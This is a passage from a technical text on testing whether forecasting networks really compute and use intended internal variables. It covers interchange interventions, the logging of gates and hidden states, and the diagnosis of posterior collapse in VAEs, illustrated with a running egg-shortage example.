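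Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to compare two pairs of shapes, and it passed the test for every possible swap. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of base and source for one intermediate variable. A practical forecaster has too many inputs to test every combination, so the designer has to test a sample.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own group of activations. For a network trained on the same kind of task, Geiger and colleagues report in the computational-explanation paper that no grouping of individual activations matched the algorithm. They found a match only after rotating the activations, which replaces them with weighted sums of one another. A method called distributed alignment search trains the weights in these sums until the swaps give the algorithm's answers.

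### Matching any network to any algorithm

When the map is trained, a high score may reflect the map more than the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that, for each layer, every possible output results from some setting of that layer. It also assumes that the network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.

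Intuitively, if the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute from them what the algorithm would compute. It can then produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Such a map could make a forecaster appear to contain a working shortage variable even if the forecaster has no step that computes shortage.

Sutter and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find such maps. In a small network with random weights, a complex map reached over 80 percent interchange accuracy on the task of comparing two pairs, where guessing gives about 50 percent. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Complex maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models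 with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Complex maps also removed evidence about where a variable was. In the network trained to compare pairs, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, which use only weighted sums, but was nearly perfect in every layer with a complex map.

### Restricting the map and testing new inputs

One reply is to allow only simple maps. In the language-model experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability at the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy. In the computational-explanation paper, Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm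 depends on which maps are allowed. They think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

Unlike someone searching a network for an unknown variable, the designer of r has no map to train, because the specification already defines which number is r and how to read it. If the regime is spread over a hidden state of 64 numbers, the designer has to do some searching. The designer should then fix the type of map in advance and also fit it to an untrained copy of the network. If the match is equally good there, the match in the trained network is no evidence that training produced the variable.

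Another reply is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map had low accuracy on the new names. But their maps generalised to unseen examples that resembled the training data, so an ordinary held-out sample is not a strong enough test. For the egg forecaster, a map fitted to December shortages should also have to work in June.

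Even these two precautions together can fail. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with singular or plural subjects. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing later, so it cannot affect the output. But a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Suppose the neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the map gives the two directions equal weight. Swapping the combined variable between sentences that differ only in gender then moves the verb direction by 1, half the difference in the neuron. If that is enough to change "is" to "are", gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it that way. Testing on new sentences would not reveal the mistake, because the neuron records gender in those sentences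 too.

They also found such features in trained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Matching an algorithm under interventions is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses the feature. In the egg forecaster, a learned map could combine an ignored r with some other direction that raises the forecast. Overwriting r alone would reveal that r is ignored, because the forecast would not change. The specification should require the tests of use and response to change only r.

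## Recording gates and hidden states during training and forecasting

The easiest way to check an internal variable is to log it, which means saving its values while the model runs. The model computes these values anyway, so logging needs no extra training and little storage. The egg store's year of shelf checks at 20 branches covers 1,040 weeks of sales. Logging r for those weeks produces 1,040 numbers, and logging a hidden state of 64 numbers produces about 67,000, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte.

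A log can quickly rule out an intended role. If r is 0.5 in every week, it carries no information about shortages. Confirming a role is harder because the calendar version of r also rises and falls. We also can't tell from a log of r alone whether the later layers use it.

### What to record

If one week in 50 has a shortage, an r that works perfectly averages 0.02, and so does an r stuck at 0.02. The log should therefore record the value for every input, along with its date and branch. The standard deviation across inputs then distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.14 for the working r and 0 for the stuck one. Some models forecast several series, called channels, at once and have a gate for each, so their logs need a value for every channel.

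*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) studies networks that run the same layers repeatedly until a learned gate stops them. When training strongly penalised departures from a preset distribution of stopping points, the gate stopped the network after nearly the same number of repetitions each time.

A gate that ends training at 0.5 may have started there, so the log should include starting values. In *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (2026), the gates' starting values made a larger difference than either of two techniques that randomly disturb a network during training to prevent overfitting. Every run learned the task when the starting values suited the length of time the network had to remember. With conventional values, most setups had not learned the task on the longest sequences after 5,000 training updates. The experimenters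 chose the lengths to produce such failures, so the ranking might differ on other tasks.

Some models round a gate to 0 or 1 before using it. *DynamicGate MLP Conditional Computation via Learned Structural Dropout and Input Dependent Gating* (2026) recommends logging the gate both before and after rounding. If the original value is high but the rounded value is 0, the rounding threshold is too high. If the original value drops quickly to 0, one likely cause is that the training penalty on open gates grew too fast.

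A gate's value also doesn't show how much passes through it. A gate of 0.5 adds 50 cartons to the forecast if its branch outputs 100, but only one carton if the branch outputs 2. The log should therefore also include the size of each branch's output. For a latent variable that the model infers as a probability distribution, the log should include the KL divergence for each dimension, which helps detect posterior collapse.

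Once the outcomes are known, the designer can check whether a gate gave more weight to the better branch. *Knob* (2026) scores this for a gate that mixes two branches. The score is the probability that the gate gives the first branch more weight in a random case where that branch is better than in a random case where the other is better. A gate whose weights are unrelated to which branch is better scores 0.5. In *Knob*'s experiments, the score was well above 0.5 and rose during training. A high score would not prove that r stands for shortages, because r would also score well for being 1 after the school holidays described earlier, when there was no shortage.

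### When to record, and how to compare runs

The designer should log the variable before training, at regular points during it, and afterwards on held-out data. Many developers use early stopping, where they measure the error on separate validation data after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and stop training when the error no longer improves. They keep the checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, with the lowest error. The log should identify this checkpoint and include values from it, because the gate values at the end of training may come from a version of the model that nobody uses.

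Logging can continue once the model is in use. Suppose r averaged 0.02 on held-out data and 0.3 in the model's first month at the store. Either shortages have become common or something new is raising r, and both are worth investigating.

The designer can check whether a pattern is reliable by training the network from several random seeds, which set its starting weights. The variable r has a fixed place in the design, so its values can be compared across the trained copies on the same weeks. The same information may be stored in different hidden units in each copy, so for hidden states it makes more sense to compare quantities that do not depend on the arrangement of units, such as how far apart the states for two particular weeks are relative to other pairs.

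To compare a gate across datasets, the designer needs to know on which datasets it should have been open. If the gate admits an extra source of information, one way to find out is to train the model with and without that source, using the same seed, and compare the errors. The gate should be lower on datasets where the extra source increases the error.

### A gate that was supposed to close

Many forecasters see only a short window of recent data. Designers sometimes add a retrieval plug-in, which looks up what happened after similar moments in the training data. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, built a simple plug-in to study when this is useful. For each channel, it sorts values into five bins and stores the average of what followed each pattern of three consecutive bins. To make a forecast, it looks up the latest pattern,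 and a small network adjusts the result. A gate g for each channel then mixes this retrieved forecast with that of the main forecaster:

forecast = (1 − g) × main forecast + g × retrieved forecast

Every gate started at 0.5 and was meant to close on channels where retrieval made the forecasts worse. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that, if the rest of the model stays fixed, the best gate setting has an expected squared error no higher than the main forecast alone, because the gate can always approach 0. If every setting above 0 increases the error, the best gate approaches 0.

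The forecast errors seemed consistent with this design. With a window of only 12 time steps, the plug-in lowered the average MSE on five of seven standard datasets. It raised the MSE by 4.8 percent on ETTh2 and 3.0 percent on ETTm2, two datasets of electricity transformer records. Two published plug-ins raised it by 50 and 55 percent on ETTh2. From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the gate had mostly closed where retrieval was harmful.

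Cakiroglu and colleagues then logged the gates in 14 training runs, covering all seven datasets and two forecast lengths, with DLinear, a simple linear model, as the main forecaster. All 178 gates ended between 0.430 and 0.572. The median was 0.4945 on datasets where retrieval hurt and 0.4935 on the others, so by this measure the gates were very slightly more open where they should have closed. A rank test gave some evidence of closing (p = 0.043), but a difference this small has no practical effect.

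Cakiroglu and colleagues conclude that early stopping limited the damage. On ETTh2 and ETTm2, the best checkpoint came from epochs 1 to 3, compared with epochs 8 to 10 on the datasets where retrieval helped. After so little training, the retrieval branch's outputs on ETTh2 still averaged only 0.08 times the size of the main forecaster's. This ratio was between 0.16 and 0.45 on the datasets where retrieval helped.

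The gate and the ratio together show how much retrieval contributes. Assuming the ratio compares outputs before the gate weights them, a gate of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.08 make retrieval's contribution 8 percent as large as the main forecaster's. The logged run with the largest error increase on ETTm2, 13.6 percent, had an average gate of 0.46 and a ratio of 0.38, which make retrieval's contribution about 32 percent as large (0.46 × 0.38 / 0.54). The two gates are almost the same, so logging only the gates would not have revealed this difference. The ETTm2 run also shows that early stopping does not guarantee protection against an increase in error.

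The gates stayed near 0.5 even on datasets that trained for longer, so early stopping doesn't explain why they moved so little. One possible reason is that the model can produce the same forecast with a gate of 0.5 as with a closed gate. The small network can shrink the retrieved forecast to zero, and the main forecaster can double its output to compensate. The proof about the best gate holds those other parts fixed, but in training they all change together.

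The evidence for early stopping is also limited to a pattern across 14 runs with one main forecaster. Training past the best epoch on ETTh2 and ETTm2 would test the explanation more directly, since the retrieval branch should then grow and do more harm if it is correct. The largest error increase with this plug-in, 31.5 percent, came with a different main forecaster on ETTh2, and Cakiroglu and colleagues did not log that case. The corresponding DLinear run used the checkpoint from epoch 1, and its average gate of 0.499 and ratio of 0.08 can't account for such a large increase.

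The gates behaved more as intended on one dataset, Traffic, which records how busy roads are. They tended to be more open on channels with stronger repeating cycles, where retrieval can help more. The rank correlations were 0.73 and 0.76 at the two forecast lengths, with 20 channels each. But the gates on Traffic stayed within the same narrow range around 0.5. Across all the datasets with strong shared cycles, the correlation was −0.16.

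Cakiroglu and colleagues also tested the plug-in on daily sales from Walmart stores. For individual products, which sell nothing on most days, they write that "the learned gate disengages". Their evidence is that the error with the plug-in stayed within 0.5 percent of the main forecaster's, whereas repeating the last week of sales made it 60 percent worse. But the logged runs cover only the seven standard datasets, so the claim about the gate is an inference from the error, and the log had contradicted a similar inference on ETTh2. The error could also have stayed close if the gate was half open and the retrieval branch was small, or if the retrieved forecast hardly differed from the main one, so that the gate had little effect. Logging the gates and branch sizes on the retail series would show whether the gate closes.

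*Architecture–Optimization Co-Design for Physics-Informed Neural Networks via Layer-wise Coordinate Adaptation* (2026) tracks gates in networks that solve physical equations and finds that they depart from equal weighting during training. Shuffling the gate values among inputs also made the predictions worse on all three problems. This showed that the predictions depended on matching each gate value to its input, which could not be learned from recording the gates alone.

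### When the average hides the information

A gate log can also make a useful variable look useless. In *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, Foo and Chang (2026) tried to estimate the revision scale, which is the typical size of the change that the next observation will make to a forecast, given everything observed so far. This change may be considerable when the forecaster is unsure which regime is in force, but it is usually small when the regime is clear.

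Recurrent networks such as the LSTM have forget gates, which set how much of the old state to keep. Foo and Chang suggested in earlier work that the average forget gate roughly equals the revision scale at one step divided by its value at the previous step. If that were right, anyone with a trained network could read changes in the revision scale from recorded gate values, without fitting another model.

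The experiments covered two types of gated network, each with 32 hidden units, trained on three kinds of simulated data with three strengths of recurrent connection, for 18 combinations in total. Because the data were simulated, the true revision scale could be calculated. It is constant in one kind of data, so only the other 12 combinations can test whether gates follow it. The networks had learned to forecast, with an MSE of 57 to 64 percent of the data's variance.

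The average gate failed the test, as its rank correlation with the proposed ratio was between −0.04 and 0.07. Its correlation with the revision scale itself was at most 0.13 in absolute value for 11 of the 12 combinations, and 0.22 for the other.

The individual gates still varied. In the four networks that Foo and Chang examined more closely, single gates had standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.20, while the average of all 32 gates had a standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.04. The average varied less because movements in opposite directions cancel out. If one gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while another falls from 0.8 to 0.2, their average stays at 0.5.

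Foo and Chang then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of all 32 gates, to the true revision scale on half of the test sequences and tested it on the other half. The table compares the probe's correlation with those of the average gate and the best single gate, giving only the absolute value for the single gate. A hidden regime changes the level of the series in the first kind of data and how strongly each value depends on the previous one in the second.

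| What the regime changes | Network | Average gate | Best single gate | All 32 gates, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | LSTM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Level | GRU | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Dependence on last value | LSTM | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Dependence on last value | GRU | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

In three of the four networks, inspecting every gate separately would have revealed almost nothing. The probe was better at ranking moments by revision scale than at predicting the scale's value. On the data with changing levels, it explained only 47 and 57 percent of the variance, compared with 89 and 86 percent on the other data.

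So a flat average does not show that the gates lack information. But the probe does not make the original idea work either, because fitting it requires the true revision scale, which real data don't provide. The probe also does not show whether the network uses this information to forecast, and fitting one properly requires its own controls.

Reading gates one at a time can also mislead when the model multiplies them together. If one gate is 0, the product is 0 whatever the others are, so a second gate can vary widely without any effect. *PERSIST* (2026), which describes a system for finding cuts between shots in video, multiplies three gates. To measure each gate's contribution, its developers retrained the system with that gate held at 1. On natural footage, removing any one gate increased false detections. The contributions did not add up, since removing one of the gates did more harm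 than removing it together with another.

### Disordered hidden states

A hidden state has too many numbers to read individually, so a log of it needs a summary. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to States*, measured how far the state moves from one time step to the next. They trained iTransformer, a widely used forecasting network, on hourly electricity use by 321 customers. The average normalized distance between adjacent time steps was 12.94 in the data and 94.03 in the network's internal representation. In two-dimensional plots, neighbouring hours lay close together in the data but were scattered in the representation. The main repeating cycles were also weaker in the representation. Yang and colleagues call this "latent chaos" and report the same pattern for a second network and a second dataset.

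They blame the way developers train forecasters. MAE and MSE measure prediction error at each time step but do not directly constrain how the internal states change between steps. The data may also leave out much of the system that produced them, so a network can reduce its error by learning simple regularities, such as daily cycles, without learning how the system works.

Their remedy, LatentTSF, has two stages. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns the observations at one time step into a list of numbers and then reconstructs the observations from it. They freeze the autoencoder and use it to convert past and future observations into these lists, which they treat as the system's states. They then train an ordinary forecaster to predict the future states from the past ones. The loss combines the squared distance between the predicted and actual states with a penalty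 for differences in their direction. The autoencoder converts the predicted states back into a forecast.

Yang and colleagues applied the remedy to six forecasters on six datasets, and accuracy, measured by average MSE, improved in 35 of the 36 combinations. The average MSE rose only for DLinear on Traffic, from 0.525 to 0.552. For iTransformer on the electricity data, it fell from 0.268 to 0.194.

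This is only weak evidence that disordered states caused the higher error. LatentTSF changes what the forecaster receives, what it predicts and how training scores it, and any of these changes could help. Neither stage directly rewards smooth movement, since the autoencoder handles each time step separately. Yang and colleagues also report that consecutive states are more alike than consecutive observations, with a similarity of 0.967 against 0.894 on the electricity data. But the comparison is with the raw data, so it does not measure an improvement over an ordinary forecaster's states.

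The electricity example is also not a clear case of an accurate model with disordered states, because with ordinary training iTransformer had a worse MSE (0.268) than four of the other five forecasters, including DLinear (0.201).

Yang and colleagues argue that latent chaos makes forecasts less reliable when the data are noisy or incomplete. In their tests on one of the transformer datasets, LatentTSF had the lower error at every level of corruption. It also had the lower error on clean data, so whether its advantage grew with corruption is more relevant to their argument. For PatchTST, another neural forecaster, the advantage in MSE rose from 0.019 on clean data to 0.028 with 30 percent of the inputs missing. For DLinear, it fell slightly, from 0.008 to 0.007.

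Distances in different spaces are hard to compare. If a network doubled all its activations and halved the weights that read them, the distances would double but the forecasts would stay the same. Normalization can correct for this, but it is simpler to stay within one space and divide the average distance between states at adjacent time steps by the average distance between states at random time steps. A ratio near 1 means that adjacent states are no more alike than random ones.

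Even then, disorder is a failure only if the state is meant to change in an orderly way over time. iTransformer turns each customer's whole series into a single representation instead of building one state for each hour, so its design doesn't require a state that moves smoothly from hour to hour. Yang and colleagues distinguish coherence from smoothness, and accept that a real change of regime can make the state jump, provided the jump is predictable from the data. An average distance can't distinguish such a jump from disorder. A variable for soil moisture should usually change gradually between rainstorms, so frequent large jumps on dry days would be a warning sign. But the egg forecaster's r should jump from 0 to 1 when a delivery falls short. If it rose gradually over several weeks, it would look more orderly but miss the shortage.

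## Detecting a latent variable that the forecaster ignores

The best-studied way for a latent variable to fail is posterior collapse. The model should infer the variable's distribution from the data, but after training it infers the same distribution for every input, and the forecast no longer depends on the variable. This often happens in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder network, which turns data into a probability distribution over a latent variable z, and a decoder network, which turns a sample of z into a prediction. In a forecasting VAE, the decoder predicts the future y, usually from the history x as well as z. For the egg store, z could stand for the regime, either shortage or normal.

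### The evidence lower bound

Training should make the model assign a high probability to what happened, which means maximising log p(y|x). Calculating this exactly requires averaging over every possible z, weighted by the prior p(z|x), which is the distribution of z before y is known. That is usually too slow for a neural network. Bayes' rule offers a way round, since for any value of z:

log p(y|x) = log p(y|x,z) + log p(z|x) − log p(z|x,y)

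The last term contains the true posterior, the distribution of z once y is known. The encoder's distribution q(z) approximates it. Averaging both sides over z drawn from q, then adding and subtracting log q(z), gives:

log p(y|x) = average of log p(y|x,z) − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ true posterior)

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last one leaves a quantity that cannot exceed log p(y|x). This is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which VAEs maximise:

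ELBO = average of log p(y|x,z) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term, called reconstruction, rewards values of z that help predict y. The second penalizes any difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior.

Forecasters differ in what data the encoder uses. In *VLBM* (2026), the encoder receives future data during training, but at test time the model draws the latent variable z from a prior conditioned only on the history. The encoder in *Beyond Static Positional Encoding* (2026) receives only the history during both training and testing.

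### Why ignoring the latent can cost nothing

Suppose shortages occur in half of all weeks. The chance that a day has no egg sales is 0.9 in a shortage week and 0.1 in a normal week. The forecaster predicts two days of the same week, and neither has any sales. The true probability of this is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, and its logarithm is −0.892.

The first model uses z. Its encoder takes both days as input and gives a shortage the correct probability, 0.405 / 0.41 = 0.988. The reconstruction term is 0.988 × ln 0.81 + 0.012 × ln 0.01, or about −0.264. The KL divergence from the 50–50 prior is 0.627, so the ELBO is −0.892.

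Now suppose the encoder outputs 50–50 every week, so the KL divergence is 0 and z carries no information about the week. If the decoder takes the previous day's sales as input, it assigns zero sales a probability of 0.5 on the first day and 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82 on the second. The ELBO is ln 0.5 + ln 0.82, which is again −0.892.

The same holds for any number of days, because the probability of a sequence is the product of each day's probability given the days before, and a flexible enough decoder can learn these probabilities directly. An imperfect encoder can even make using z worse than ignoring it. For example, if the encoder gave a shortage a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.988, the ELBO would fall to −1.282. If the decoder could not condition on the first day, z would help more, because without z the decoder would give each day a probability of 0.5 and the ELBO would be −1.386.

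### Equal scores with different latent use

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) splits the ELBO into two parts. The rate R is the average KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior, and the distortion D is the negative of the average reconstruction term. The ELBO equals −(R + D). In the two-day example, using z raises the rate by about 0.63 and lowers the distortion by the same amount.

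They also prove that the mutual information between the data and z, which measures how much each reveals about the other, lies between H − D and R. H is the entropy of the data, which the model can't change. If the networks are flexible enough, every model with D = H − R has the same ELBO, from one that ignores z (R = 0) to one that stores everything in z (D = 0).

Alemi and colleagues generated simple data from a hidden variable with two values. The data and the variable shared 0.5 nats of information (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A model trained on the ELBO matched the data's distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model again with a target rate of 0.5 nats, it matched the distribution equally well, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and recovered the two values. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same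 results.

Alemi and colleagues trained one architecture on images of handwritten digits, using slightly different weights on the KL term. One version had an ELBO of −80.6 and a rate of 0.0004, and it reconstructed an 8 as a 3. Another had an ELBO of −80.3 and a rate of 6.2, and its reconstructions preserved the digit and stroke width. They recommend reporting rate and distortion separately, which would have exposed the difference.

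### Four measurements and what they miss

In most VAEs, the prior for each dimension of z is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Four measurements help to detect collapse:

- KL per dimension is the average over inputs of ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).
- Active units are dimensions in which the variance of μ across inputs exceeds a threshold, usually 0.01.
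- Mutual information is the average KL divergence minus KL(q̄ ‖ prior), where q̄ is the average of the encoder's distributions over all inputs.
- Resampling loss is the drop in the average of log p(y|x,z) when z comes from the prior instead of the encoder.

Suppose a forecaster with four latent dimensions predicts demand for eggs and milk, in units chosen so that the remaining noise has a variance of 1. The first dimension records whether egg demand is 1.5 units above or below normal, and the second records whether milk demand is 1.2 units above or below normal. The third has collapsed. The fourth records whether it rained, but the decoder doesn't use it. High and low weeks are equally common for each product, as are wet and dry weeks, and the three factors are independent.

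| Dimension | μ | σ | KL | Variance of μ | Mutual information | Resampling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (eggs) | ±0.8 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.44 |
| 2 (milk) | ±0.6 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 3 (collapsed) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (rain, unread) | ±0.8 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0 |

The decoder forecasts egg demand as 1.2 × the first dimension and milk demand as 0.72 × the second. When the first dimension comes from the encoder, the expected squared error of the egg forecast, excluding noise, is (1.5 − 1.2 × 0.8)² + 1.2² × 0.6² = 0.81. When it comes from the prior, the error is 1.5² + 1.2² = 3.69. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, switching from the encoder to the prior lowers the expected log-likelihood by half the difference, or 1.44 nats.

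All three dimensions appear to be in use according to the first three measurements, and only the resampling loss shows that the forecaster ignores two of them. Ordinary training would tend to remove the rain dimension, since it adds to the KL term without improving the forecast. But some remedies for collapse remove part of the KL penalty, so the dimension could survive.

KL can also be positive when a dimension carries no information. If μ is 1 and σ is 1 in every week, the KL is 0.5 nats, but z can't be used to distinguish one week from another. When the prior depends on the history, KL can be 0 even though z carries information. If the prior and the encoder make the same shift towards "shortage" after a run of days without sales, the KL is 0, yet z carries the regime and the decoder may rely on it. With such a prior, a KL of 0 means only that the encoder adds nothing to what the prior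 already takes from the history.

A count of active units depends on the threshold and ignores sampling noise. A dimension whose μ has a variance of 0.02 counts as active, but if σ is about 1, its samples carry at most ½ ln(1 + 0.02), or about 0.01 nats, of information about the input. Mutual information accounts for the noise, but it is hard to estimate and doesn't show whether the decoder uses z.

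The resampling loss can also be large when z carries no information. If the encoder always outputs a value near 3 and the decoder uses it as a constant, replacing it with samples from the prior will harm the forecast. Shuffling the encoder's values between weeks avoids this problem. When two dimensions carry the same information, resampling only one may have little effect because the decoder can still use the other, so it helps to resample them together as well as separately.

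In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) measures how steeply log p(y|x,z) changes with each dimension of z. This slope would also be zero for the rain dimension. Two image models had almost the same score, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but by this measure one relied on its latents 6.2 times as much as the other. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) treats a KL that levels off above zero as a sign that the model uses its latent. Its stronger evidence is that disturbing the latent partway through a forecast changed the phase of the predicted movement.

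### An active latent that does not help

In *The Latent That Never Was*, Kang (2026) found active but useless dimensions in the latent variable of a robot controller that predicts the next 100 actions from camera images and joint positions. The controller's designers added this 32-dimensional variable to capture differences in style between human demonstrations. They reported that removing the encoder cut the average success rate on two tasks from 35.3 to 2 percent, which suggests that the latent variable was essential.

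Kang could not reproduce this drop. In ten pairs of training runs with the original images, the encoder raised success by 3.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −7.0 to 13.6. No latent dimension was active at the default KL weight, and setting z to zero hardly changed the error in reconstructing the demonstrated actions. The tests did detect a useful latent in other settings. z reduced the error by 14.4 percent on a different task with a smaller KL weight, and by 84 percent on one of the original tasks without a KL penalty.

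Kang then tried free bits, a remedy that allows each dimension some KL without penalty. Up to all 32 dimensions became active, but z still gave almost no benefit. A developer who counted only active units would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

Even the 84 percent benefit could not have helped the robot directly. The encoder computes z from the demonstrated actions, which are unavailable when the robot chooses its own, so the controller sets z to zero. Any forecaster whose encoder receives future data during training has a similar problem, so the designer should repeat the resampling test, taking z from the source that will supply it in real forecasts.

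### Latent influence over the forecast horizon

A latent variable may affect the first few steps of a forecast and then fade. Li, Cheng and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Study of Posterior Stability for Time-Series Latent Diffusion*, measured this in models that generate artificial time series. An autoencoder compresses each series into a latent variable z, and a diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples of z. The decoder then generates a series one step at a time from z and the values so far. If the posterior collapses completely, z is standard normal noise, so the diffusion model is redundant.

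Their dependency measures divide the credit for each step among the decoder's inputs. The calculation starts with every input at zero and raises them all steadily to their actual values. Along the way, it adds up how much each input contributes to the change in the decoder's internal state. If Δ is the total change at step t and c(t,j) is the contribution of input j, the dependency measure is:

m(t,j) = (inner product of Δ and c(t,j)) / ‖Δ‖²

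The measures for all inputs at one step add up to 1, and some can be negative. The measure for z is the global dependency, and the measure for the previous value is the first-order local dependency. If a decoder's state were 0.2 × z + 0.8 × the previous value, and both inputs were 1, the global dependency would be 0.2 and the first-order local dependency would be 0.8.

Li and colleagues averaged these measures over 500 generated series for each of two hospital datasets, using the first 12 hours of patients' records. The global dependency fell almost exponentially towards 0 as the series went on. They then trained models on series with the time steps in random order. The decoder still depended on the previous value, with a local dependency of around 0.1 to 0.2. They call this a dependency illusion because adjacent values should no longer be related.

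Both findings have other possible explanations. Later in a series, earlier values may already show what z contains, so a good decoder could rely less on z. For example, two days without egg sales show that there is a shortage. Shuffling keeps each patient's values together, so if one patient's heart rate is always high, any reading still helps to predict the next. A fading global dependency is therefore a reason to run a resampling test at later steps, but it does not prove collapse.

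Their remedy removes the KL term and instead adds a little noise to z, using the first few steps of the diffusion process. It also gives the decoder a heavily noised z and penalises it for still assigning the real series a high probability. With these changes, the global dependency levelled off at about 0.5. The generated series also became more realistic, as the table shows for models with an LSTM decoder. The scores are Wasserstein distances between generated and real series, so lower is better.

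| Method | MIMIC (hospital) | WARDS (hospital) | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary latent diffusion | 5.19 | 7.52 | 5.87 |
| KL annealing | 4.28 | 5.74 | 3.88 |
| Hiding some past values from the decoder | 4.73 | 6.01 | 4.26 |
| Feeding z to the decoder at every step | 3.91 | 4.95 | 3.74 |
| Li and colleagues' remedy | 2.29 | 3.16 | 2.67 |

On the first dataset, training took 2 hours 50 minutes instead of 2 hours 10 minutes, and generation time barely changed. The higher dependency is unsurprising because the penalty directly discourages the decoder from ignoring z. The better scores are more informative, but the remedy also lets z have a more complicated distribution, which could explain some of the gain. The scores also measure how realistic the generated series are, not whether forecasts would improve.

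### Causes of collapse and the cost of remedies

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) traces posterior collapse to the start of training. At first, z is unrelated to the data. The decoder then begins to use z, which changes the true posterior, but the encoder adapts too slowly. The ELBO penalises the gap between the true posterior and the encoder's approximation, and the easiest way to close it is for the decoder to stop using z. The model then stays in that state, even if a better solution exists.

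They therefore update the encoder many times before each decoder update, until the mutual information stops rising. They tested this on predicting each word in a text from the previous ones. The table gives results for a set of Yahoo documents, with negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the error measure.

| Method | NLL | Mutual information | Active units (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without a latent variable | 328.0 | – | – |
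| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL weight of 0.4 | 328.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| KL weight of 0.2 | 332.2 | 3.3 | 20.4 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Extra encoder updates and annealing | 326.7 | 2.9 | 15.0 |

KL annealing, which starts training with a small KL weight and gradually raises it to 1, did not prevent collapse here. Keeping the weight low throughout training did, but a weight of 0.2 raised the error by about 3 nats. Extra encoder updates kept the latent in use without increasing the error, though training took 2.2 times as long as for an ordinary VAE. The models in the first and second-last rows have nearly equal errors, although one has no latent variable and the other has eight active dimensions.

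Weakening the decoder is another option. He et al. cite an earlier VAE with a non-recurrent decoder that reached a KL of 10.0 on the same documents, but its reported NLL bound was worse, at 332.1. Hiding the daily sales from the egg forecaster's later layers could also make its forecasts less accurate, because those layers would lose whatever the daily pattern reveals besides shortages.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, argue that collapse can occur without poor training. They prove that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of z. This follows from Bayes' rule, which changes the prior only if the likelihood varies with z. Their example is a flexible model with two clusters, fitted to data that also have two. In one best fit, each cluster models its own part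 of the data. In another, equally good fit, both clusters model the whole dataset in the same way, so knowing a point's cluster tells us nothing about the point. This explanation is compatible with the lagging encoder explanation, since a lagging encoder could lead training to the collapsed solution when several solutions are equally good.

Wang and colleagues rule out exact collapse by using a decoder that must produce a different distribution for every value of z, but the distributions could still be almost identical. On Yelp reviews, their method had 70 percent of latent dimensions active, compared with 20 percent for He and colleagues' method, but its log-likelihood was worse (−634.2 against −631.0). The computation needed for training can also grow quadratically with the number of parameters, rather than linearly.

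*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies decoders whose only input is z and which add normal noise of a fixed variance. It derives an approximate rule that collapse occurs when this variance exceeds the variance of the data in the direction where the data vary most. In simulated data where that variance was 1, the KL fell to 0 once the noise variance passed 1. For a forecaster that also receives the history, the noise variance should presumably be compared with the variation that the history leaves unexplained.

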